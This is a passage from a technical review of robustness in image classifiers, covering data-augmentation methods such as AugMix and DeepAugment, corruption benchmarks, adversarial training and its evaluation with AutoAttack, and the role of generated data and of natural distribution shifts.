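JS = ⅓[KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], with KL(p‖M) = Σ p ln(p/M) over the classes

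Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original image, 0.9 on one version and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.19λ. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the penalty would be zero. The penalty can't exceed λ ln 3 (about 1.1λ), so one badly distorted version can't dominate the training.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part contributes (error in per cent):

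| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with the penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains, with the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random variety alone accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-C, it also beat AutoAugment, a 2018 method that searches for the combinations of operations that give the highest accuracy on ordinary images. AutoAugment's error was 23.9% when operations that overlap the test corruptions were removed. On ImageNet-C, however, AutoAugment did better than random chains, and AugMix did better than both.

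AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, measured relative to AlexNet, from 80.6% to 68.4%. The highest error on any single corruption fell from 91% (elastic warping) to 80% (glass blur), and the error on clean photographs fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The largest gain was on low contrast, where the error fell from 79% to 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out contrast, brightness and sharpness adjustments, along with all noise and blur. But they kept an operation that evens out the distribution of brightness values, which also changes contrast and may explain part of the gain.

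### Other sources of variety

DeepAugment uses neural networks to alter images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) used one network that compresses images and another that sharpens them. They randomly damaged these networks while they processed each training picture, for instance by setting some internal values to zero or flipping their signs. The resulting pictures had odd textures and colours but recognisable objects. The classifier trained on these pictures and the clean ones together.

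*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training pictures with patterns from outside the dataset. The patterns come from a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images made to activate particular units of a network strongly. The program adds or multiplies these into the training picture in up to four rounds and keeps the picture's label. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing in fractals and feature visualisations gave an error of 30.5%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary photographs from the internet.

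*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but chooses the blending weights to make the image as hard to classify as possible. It adjusts m and the three chain weights over several steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Wang and colleagues also had to change the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, because the blends were so varied.

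The published gains on ImageNet-C start from different baselines, so each method needs comparing with its own (mean corruption error in per cent):

| | Network | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| DeepAugment | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| PixMix | ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 65.8 |
| AugMax | ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 82.6 |

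AugMax outperformed AugMix by only half a point on the same network (82.6% against 83.1%) and took about 45% longer to train. Making the training images harder without keeping them varied gave worse results than ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues also chose the strengths of the operations to fool the network, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 38.7%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training, 62.7% for AugMix and 64.0% for AugMax.

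### Distance to the nearest training alteration

All these methods leave the benchmark's own corruptions out of training. Mintun and colleagues asked whether the methods succeed because some of their transformations resemble those corruptions. Answering this requires a way to measure similarity.

They took the values in the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network, h(x), as a description of an image. An alteration t then has the description

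f(t) = average over images of h(t(x)) − h(x)

which records how t typically moves an image in the network's internal space. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a corruption is

min over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where c ranges over random instances of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from each scheme and kept only the closest.

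Comparing the scheme's average with the corruption's average works badly, as a small experiment shows. Networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. As the share of noise in the training mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the test error hardly changed until the share was almost zero. The minimal sample distance also stayed low. Networks can evidently learn a good deal from rare examples, so a scheme needs to come close to a corruption only occasionally.

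For the main test, Mintun and colleagues used all 2⁹ = 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations as augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its errors on CIFAR-10-C with the scheme's distance from each corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions (a value of 1 would mean that the schemes fall in the same order by distance and by error). It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. As one might expect, solarising, which creates bright pixels, brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, and sideways shifts brought it closer to motion blur.

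This correlation could have another cause, but the researchers also tested the effect of distance directly, by selecting alterations by their distance from the test corruptions and training on them. AugMix normally generates about 5 million different alterations during training. A random 1,000 of these worked as well as all of them, and the 100 closest to the test corruptions worked slightly better. Training only on close alterations improved results by about 1 point at most, while training only on distant ones worsened them by about 5. Adding unrelated alterations to a scheme therefore does little harm as long as some useful ones remain, which is probably the best argument for broad mixtures.

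### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If the gains come from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and fixed the selection before testing any augmentation method. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, includes checkerboard patches, concentric waves, sparkles and the wavy distortion of light through water.

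The table shows each method's average error in per cent, its gain over ordinary training in percentage points, and its error on the worst of the ten new corruptions. (Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the picture. Adversarial noise training is the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues.)

| | Error, C | Error, C̄ | Gain, C | Gain, C̄ | Worst, C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | 84.7 |
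| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 86.5 |
| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 79.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 76.4 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 76.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 74.3 |

Every method lost part of its benefit on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain and AugMix kept three-fifths. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on them than on ImageNet-C.

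Error on the worst corruptions fell unevenly. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency waves by 31 percentage points but on inverse sparkles by only about 2, and the model still misclassified about three-quarters of the inverse-sparkle images. Mean error can also fall while worst-case error rises. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lowered the mean error from 27.1% to 23.8% but raised the error on colour fringing, a common lens fault, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

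A method can therefore score well on a benchmark by training on near copies of a corruption, even when the corruption itself is excluded from training. Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the alterations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten alterations and 15 corruptions, and a developer who keeps adjusting a method to do well on the same 15 can easily overfit to them. They recommend developing on some corruptions and keeping a dissimilar set for the final test.

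Near copies are still useful if images are damaged in similar ways in use, so an engineer who knows a camera's usual faults could choose alterations that resemble them. The distance measure is also imperfect. It placed one new corruption, blue noise, far from impulse noise, though the two are conceptually similar, and every method improved performance on blue noise. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% of ordinary training, and AugMix would have had 54.3%.

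PixMix did better on the new corruptions than this pattern would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it cut the error on ImageNet-C̄ from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix without its disagreement penalty reached 56.5%. Either training with fractals makes a network robust to a wider range of corruptions, or the fractals happen to resemble some of the new ones. Calculating the minimal sample distance for PixMix would help decide between these explanations.

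### The most harmful single pattern

AugMix's good averages also coexist with severe weaknesses against simple patterns. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added one wave at a time to every CIFAR-10 test picture and tried all frequencies and directions. They then trained another network with random waves as a tenth operation in AugMix. The table gives errors in per cent, where strength is the L2 norm of the wave added to each colour channel:

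| | Strength 2, mean | Strength 2, worst wave | Strength 4, mean | Strength 4, worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 88 | 68 | 90 |
| AugMix | 28 | 83 | 53 | 90 |
| AugMix with waves | 9 | 15 | 19 | 44 |

At strength 2, AugMix reduced the average error by 18 points but left the worst wave almost as harmful as before. An attacker who knew of this weakness could add the same wave to every picture. Training on waves mostly removed the weakness, even against waves twice as strong as any used in training. It also lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9%. Adding changes in brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness left that average at 10.9%, even though these changes overlap with the benchmark. AugMix may already have included similar enough changes.

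### Pictures that no software has altered

The strongest evidence that the gains don't depend on training with near copies of the test corruptions comes from images that weren't made by corrupting photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues, who developed DeepAugment, collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9% on this set. AugMix lowered it to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so the gain didn't come from better recognition in general. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs lowered the error on renditions only to 62.8%. Both methods also helped on a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs.

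These gains seem to depend on the shift being in texture or fine detail. Altering textures can't teach a network what French shops look like, and a network trained on North American shopfront photographs had an error of 56.7% on French ones, compared with 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), training on random operations raised tumour-recognition accuracy at an unseen hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, though results varied by about 7 points between runs. The same training left accuracy in the worst region of the satellite images at 34.8%.

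### Generated images and recent results

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Some newer work trains on generated images as well as altered real ones. Generated images were already common in adversarial training, but Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, found little earlier research on how they affect corruption robustness.

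They took a million pictures from a diffusion model and replaced about half of the real images in each pass through the data with generated ones. They also repainted many pictures in the styles of random paintings, and applied TrivialAugment, which alters images with randomly selected simple operations. Accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a small-picture version of ImageNet, was as follows:

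| | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C̄ | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Generated images only | 51.1 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| AugMix | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment, blanked rectangles and noise | 71.2 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| Generated images, repainting and TrivialAugment | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the full method only matched a good mixture of simple operations. On TinyImageNet it performed much better than such a mixture, but the generator there had learned from the full ImageNet dataset, so some of the gain may come from the classifier benefiting indirectly from extra photographs.

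Generated images alone helped about as much on the dissimilar corruptions as on the standard ones. This fits the idea that transformations help most on corruptions they closely resemble, since generated images don't resemble any particular corruption. The full method, which also alters textures and colours, gained 23 points on the standard corruptions (CIFAR-100-C) but 15 on the dissimilar ones (CIFAR-100-C̄).

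In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, realism was a poor guide to which generated images were useful for training. They measured how far generated images depart from real ones with a standard score, where lower is better. Repainting about half of the generated CIFAR-100 images raised the score from 3.3 to 13.1 but produced the most robust classifier. They suggest that generators produce convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that the random textures added by repainting keep the classifier from learning the wrong ones.

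The benefit was smaller for a transformer, a newer type of network, that had already been trained on ImageNet. The full method raised its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C from 54.6% to 62.0%, and on the dissimilar corruptions from 56.0% to 59.4%. Siedel and colleagues averaged these results over corruptions, so it is unclear whether accuracy on the worst corruption also improved.

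## Training on the worst perturbations, and the data this needs

At every step, adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed images. Learning to resist these attacks takes far more data than learning to classify unaltered images, so adversarial training relies heavily on generated images. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to an L∞ norm of 8/255, adversarial accuracy has risen from 44% for a 2017 model to about 75%, and extra images account for much of the gain.

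A linear model shows why it matters to search for the worst perturbation. Suppose the model gives the same weight, w, to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and every value moves up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by √3,072 wε, or about 55wε. An attacker who moves every value in the same direction changes the output by 3,072wε, which is about 55 times as much.

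### One training step

The standard method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the average loss with the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; (x + δ, y))]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

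1. Take a batch of pictures and give each a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each input value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
4. Hold the perturbed pictures fixed, compute how the loss on them changes with the parameters θ, and adjust θ to lower it.

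Without step 3, the search could move a value by 14/255, well outside the budget. Step 4 treats δ as a constant even though the best δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

The search also seems to find perturbations close to the worst that any gradient-following method could find. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few pictures, and it ended at many different perturbations that all had similar losses.

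Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same network with ordinary training got 95.2% on clean pictures. When training used a weaker search, with a single large step per picture, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that this step produces and had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Very small networks trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label.

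### Why the test has to adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it. Testing a model with one fixed attack therefore shows only whether that attack fails, and it can fail for trivial reasons. For example, multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but the top class's probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. An attack that relies on this gradient then has no direction in which to change the input.

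Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoided this problem with a loss that ignores scale. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores and the picture is correctly classified, the loss is

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃)

The loss is −0.5 for scores of 9, 6 and 3, and also for scores of 9,000, 6,000 and 3,000. One published CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under a gradient attack using cross-entropy and 0% under an attack using a version of this loss.

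AutoAttack, the test they built, combines four attacks. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the new loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth tries random square patches without using gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

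Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The model of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well, with 44.0% accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed for a particular defence may do better.

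### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a simple problem in which a single training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. In one version, each example x consists of d numbers and has a label y, which is +1 or −1. Each number equals y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier's weights w are the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label. Its prediction for a new x is the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

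Ordinary accuracy is

Φ(Σwᵢ / (σ‖w‖₂))

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the score for the correct label by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so accuracy under the worst attack is

Φ((Σwᵢ − ε Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖₂))

Each weight is 1 plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n. The errors mostly cancel in Σwᵢ, leaving about d, but they can't cancel in Σ|wᵢ| because the attacker chooses a direction for each number separately. When the errors are large, Σ|wᵢ| is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the attacker's term, εΣ|wᵢ|, stays below Σwᵢ only if n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ².

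The problem is interesting when the noise grows with the dimension as d^¼, because one example then remains enough for ordinary accuracy. Since σ² grows as √d, the number needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. With d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these accuracies in per cent:

| Training examples | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 86 |
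| 20 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Accuracy under attack passes 50% at about 7 examples. With a million dimensions and the noise scaled up accordingly, it takes about 70. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method, however clever, needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples.

The result depends on the distribution of the data, and real images are not Gaussian. In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and concluded that robust models need more examples than accurate ones, especially in high dimensions. But a mixture of two-valued features, which the black-and-white digits of MNIST resemble, needs fewer examples than a Gaussian mixture. They also note that most of the theory uses simple artificial distributions, while most of the experiments use images.

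### Unlabelled data can fill the gap

In the Gaussian problem, one labelled example already gives a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this result to replace labelled data with unlabelled data. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, used it to label a large unlabelled set, and then trained a robust model on both sets.

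Some of the new labels are wrong, but this does little harm. If 0.3% are wrong, the average of the labelled examples shrinks by about 0.6% and still points in almost the same direction. The extra examples still reduce the estimation errors that the attacker exploits. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this model the number of unlabelled examples needed is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples that would be needed.

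For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Croce and Hein measured 59.5% adversarial accuracy for their model, compared with 53.1% for a somewhat larger network trained with a similar loss and no extra pictures. The approach needs unlabelled pictures that roughly resemble the labelled ones, and this source was an unusually good match.

### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

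Later researchers added variety without collecting more photographs. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, pasted parts of training pictures into one another. Such augmentation had done little for adversarial training before, but it helped when they also averaged the model's parameters over many training steps. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added 100 million pictures from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model.

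Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues then worked out how best to divide computing power between larger networks and more pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Their best network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues switched to a transformer and trained it for much longer on the pictures generated for the 2023 study (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

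The figure for Gowal and colleagues in this table comes from the leaderboard CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*:

| | Main source of extra variety | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Basic crops and flips | 44.0 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.5 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | Pasted pictures, with averaged parameters | 60.1 |
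| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 66.1 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million better generated pictures | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 73.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | The 2023 pictures, with a transformer | 75.0 |

Progress has been slow since 2024. The top model on the RobustBench ranking in July 2026 dated from 2024 and scored 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Its last points came from a change made after training that removes small variations in the network's internal values.

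Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a classifier to produce internal features similar to the generator's, which raised a medium-sized transformer's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. In a smaller experiment, matching the generator's features raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%, but matching those of a similar network trained to classify noisy pictures lowered it to 62.6%. The benefit therefore didn't come merely from the generator having seen noisy pictures.

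### Amount, quality and variety

The rows of the table differ in network and training time as well as data, so they don't isolate the effect of the generated pictures. Wu and colleagues tested this effect more directly by varying only the share of generated pictures in training. Accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.9% with real pictures alone, 71.3% with an even mixture, 73.8% with 90% generated pictures and 73.6% with generated pictures alone. With enough generated pictures, the original photographs were almost unnecessary, except to train the generator.

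More generated pictures generally help, but developers usually train for longer too. With the 2023 method and a medium-sized network, a million generated pictures gave 63.4% accuracy, and training twice as long on the same pictures gave 64.0%. Using 20 million pictures and training three times as long as in that second run gave 67.3%. Longer training therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gain.

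Bartoldson and colleagues varied quality as well as amount. They made seven sets of pictures whose FID, a measure of distance from real pictures, ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. They trained networks of eight sizes, almost always using each picture only once, and fitted the loss as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. B and E both increase as FID gets worse, so poor pictures make each addition less effective and also raise the floor that no amount of data can get below. The fitted floor was 0.56 for pictures with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect set.

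Image quality also affected the best way to use more computing power. With ten times as much, it was best to make the network about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as many images when the images were of the lowest quality. For images with an FID of 1.76, it was best to make the network 3.6 times larger and use 2.7 times as many images.

Huang and colleagues doubt that picture quality is the main reason generated data helps. They mention evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on them concentrate the information needed for classification in fewer dimensions. These views are partly compatible, because FID gets worse both when pictures look wrong and when they are too alike, so Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments can't separate the effects of realism and variety. In Siedel and colleagues' corruption experiments, less realistic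 pictures trained the more robust classifier, which is another reason to test the two separately.

### A ceiling below 100%

The fitted formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

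They suspected that some attacked pictures no longer show the labelled object, so three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% of these correctly, compared with about 89% of the unaltered originals. If people would also correctly label every attacked picture that the model got right, their accuracy across all the attacked test pictures would be 90.5%.

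Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the team judged 727 pictures invalid. Some were unclear, but in 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the model, often because the picture now showed a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%. Three people from one research team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision. Still, a perfect score on this benchmark is probably the wrong goal, and the model scores well below people on the valid pictures.

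### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, but 3.5 for CIFAR-10 models trained against the weaker L2 budget of 0.5. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar network because no accuracy figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap for the L∞ models was 7.9 points.

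Extra data has reduced this loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The best model of Wu and colleagues classifies 95.8% of them correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. But the best ordinary models reach 99.5%.

Developers can also adjust the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy. Many use the TRADES loss, which is the ordinary loss plus β times a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of a picture. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while adversarial accuracy peaked at 71.3% and ended at 70.7%. Setting β too high can therefore reduce clean accuracy without improving adversarial accuracy.

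Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, as in this example modeled on Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time and can't be changed by an attacker. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03y plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their sum has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each of these features by 0.06 can turn every 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust model has to ignore these features, which limits its accuracy to 95% however much data it is trained on.

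In this example, more data widens the gap between the ordinary model and the robust one. With 100 training examples, estimates of the 10,000 weak features are so poor that a classifier using them is right only about 81% of the time. The ordinary model then gains little from them and performs about as well as the robust one. With 10,000 examples, that classifier is right 99.8% of the time, and the ordinary model outperforms the robust one. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that the gap can widen this way in Gaussian and two-valued models, and identified conditions under which further data eventually narrows it.

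Researchers do not yet know which account fits photographs better. People recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that a classifier could be both more accurate and more robust than current ones. Clean and adversarial accuracy have also risen together as generated data improved.

### Overfitting, and attacks outside the training budget

A model trained against a strong attack can still overfit. Its adversarial accuracy on test pictures starts to fall while the training loss keeps improving and clean test accuracy stays steady, so someone who tracks only clean accuracy would miss the problem. Huang and colleagues think training on large amounts of generated data is probably the most effective remedy so far. Stopping training early also helps, as does choosing the saved version of the model that is most accurate under attack on pictures held out from training.

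Training a model against one type of perturbation only partly protects it against others. The 2023 model trained against L∞ attacks has 70.7% accuracy against L∞ attacks within its training limit and 69.8% against L2 perturbations of size up to 0.5. Wu and colleagues trained a model against those L2 perturbations and reached 86.1%. A 2023 change to the network's design raised accuracy against L∞ attacks by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy against L2 attacks by 1.1 points.

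Extra data can have similarly mixed effects. When Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the training of an ImageNet transformer, accuracy under the L∞ attack it trained on rose from 51.6% to 54.9%, but accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 2.0 fell from 53.3% to 50.8%. Another type of network improved on both, so the drop isn't a general rule, but it is a good reason to test more than one kind of attack.

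Some changes lie outside these budgets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions earlier findings that simply shifting or rotating a picture can fool leading models. Adversarial training can also make models more vulnerable to some corruptions, such as fog.

### Effects on spurious features

Adversarial training may change how much a model relies on misleading features such as the background of a bird picture. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can increase this reliance. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out conditions under which it decreases it.

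They studied linear classifiers with one core feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature, which matches it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. To simplify the mathematics, they trained one classifier, perturbed the data against it, and trained a second on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature was uninformative.

Suppose, for example, that both features centre on +1 or −1 and ζ is 60%. For examples with a positive label, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious one only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers these averages to 0.9 and 0.1. The spurious feature loses half its average signal and the core feature loses a tenth, so the second classifier should rely less on the spurious one. An L2 attack changes features in proportion to their weights, so it has much less effect on a spurious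 feature that the first classifier hardly uses.

When ζ is close to 100%, this advantage disappears, and the outcome depends on which feature separates the classes better. If the core feature averages 0.5 and the spurious one averages 2, an L∞ budget of 0.1 removes 20% of the first and 5% of the second, which pushes the classifier towards the spurious feature. If the core feature separates the classes better, L∞ perturbations can still help.

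Wang, Pan and Wang found the same pattern when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But all their experiments used artificial data with two features. In photographs, nobody can easily measure how well a bird's shape separates the classes compared with its background, so engineers can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular model.

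## Diverse data sources and performance on naturally different data

Robustness to synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur, poorly predicts accuracy under natural shifts, where the images are unaltered but come from a different source. Training on more varied sources helps more, sometimes a great deal, but part of the benefit comes from including the same kinds of images in the training data as in the test.

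### Two hundred models on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones that served as the baseline, 86 that developers had tried to make robust through adversarial training, special data augmentation or changes to the network, and others trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. The synthetic tests used 38 corruptions, pictures repainted in other styles, and adversarial attacks. The natural tests used ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

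Synthetic tests are a poor substitute for natural ones. Models with high effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data beyond what their standard accuracy predicts) on synthetic tests did not reliably have it on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was weak for corruptions (0.24) and close to zero for attacks (−0.05). A few individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur and altered brightness, were better predictors. But models trained on those corruptions gained little effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the correlation gives no reason to train on them.

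A better choice of corruptions might improve the prediction somewhat. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by how much training on each one helps with the others. They then built many small benchmarks at random and compared 21 models' drops in accuracy on each benchmark with their drops on ObjectNet. The average correlation was 0.70 with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.76 with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.80 with three from each. These figures are much higher than 0.24, but Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy. More accurate models tend to have smaller drops on many tests, which probably accounts for some of the correlation.

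Extra training data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. These are the effective robustness figures on ImageNetV2 for some of the models with the most data:

| Model | Training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
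| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet and 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

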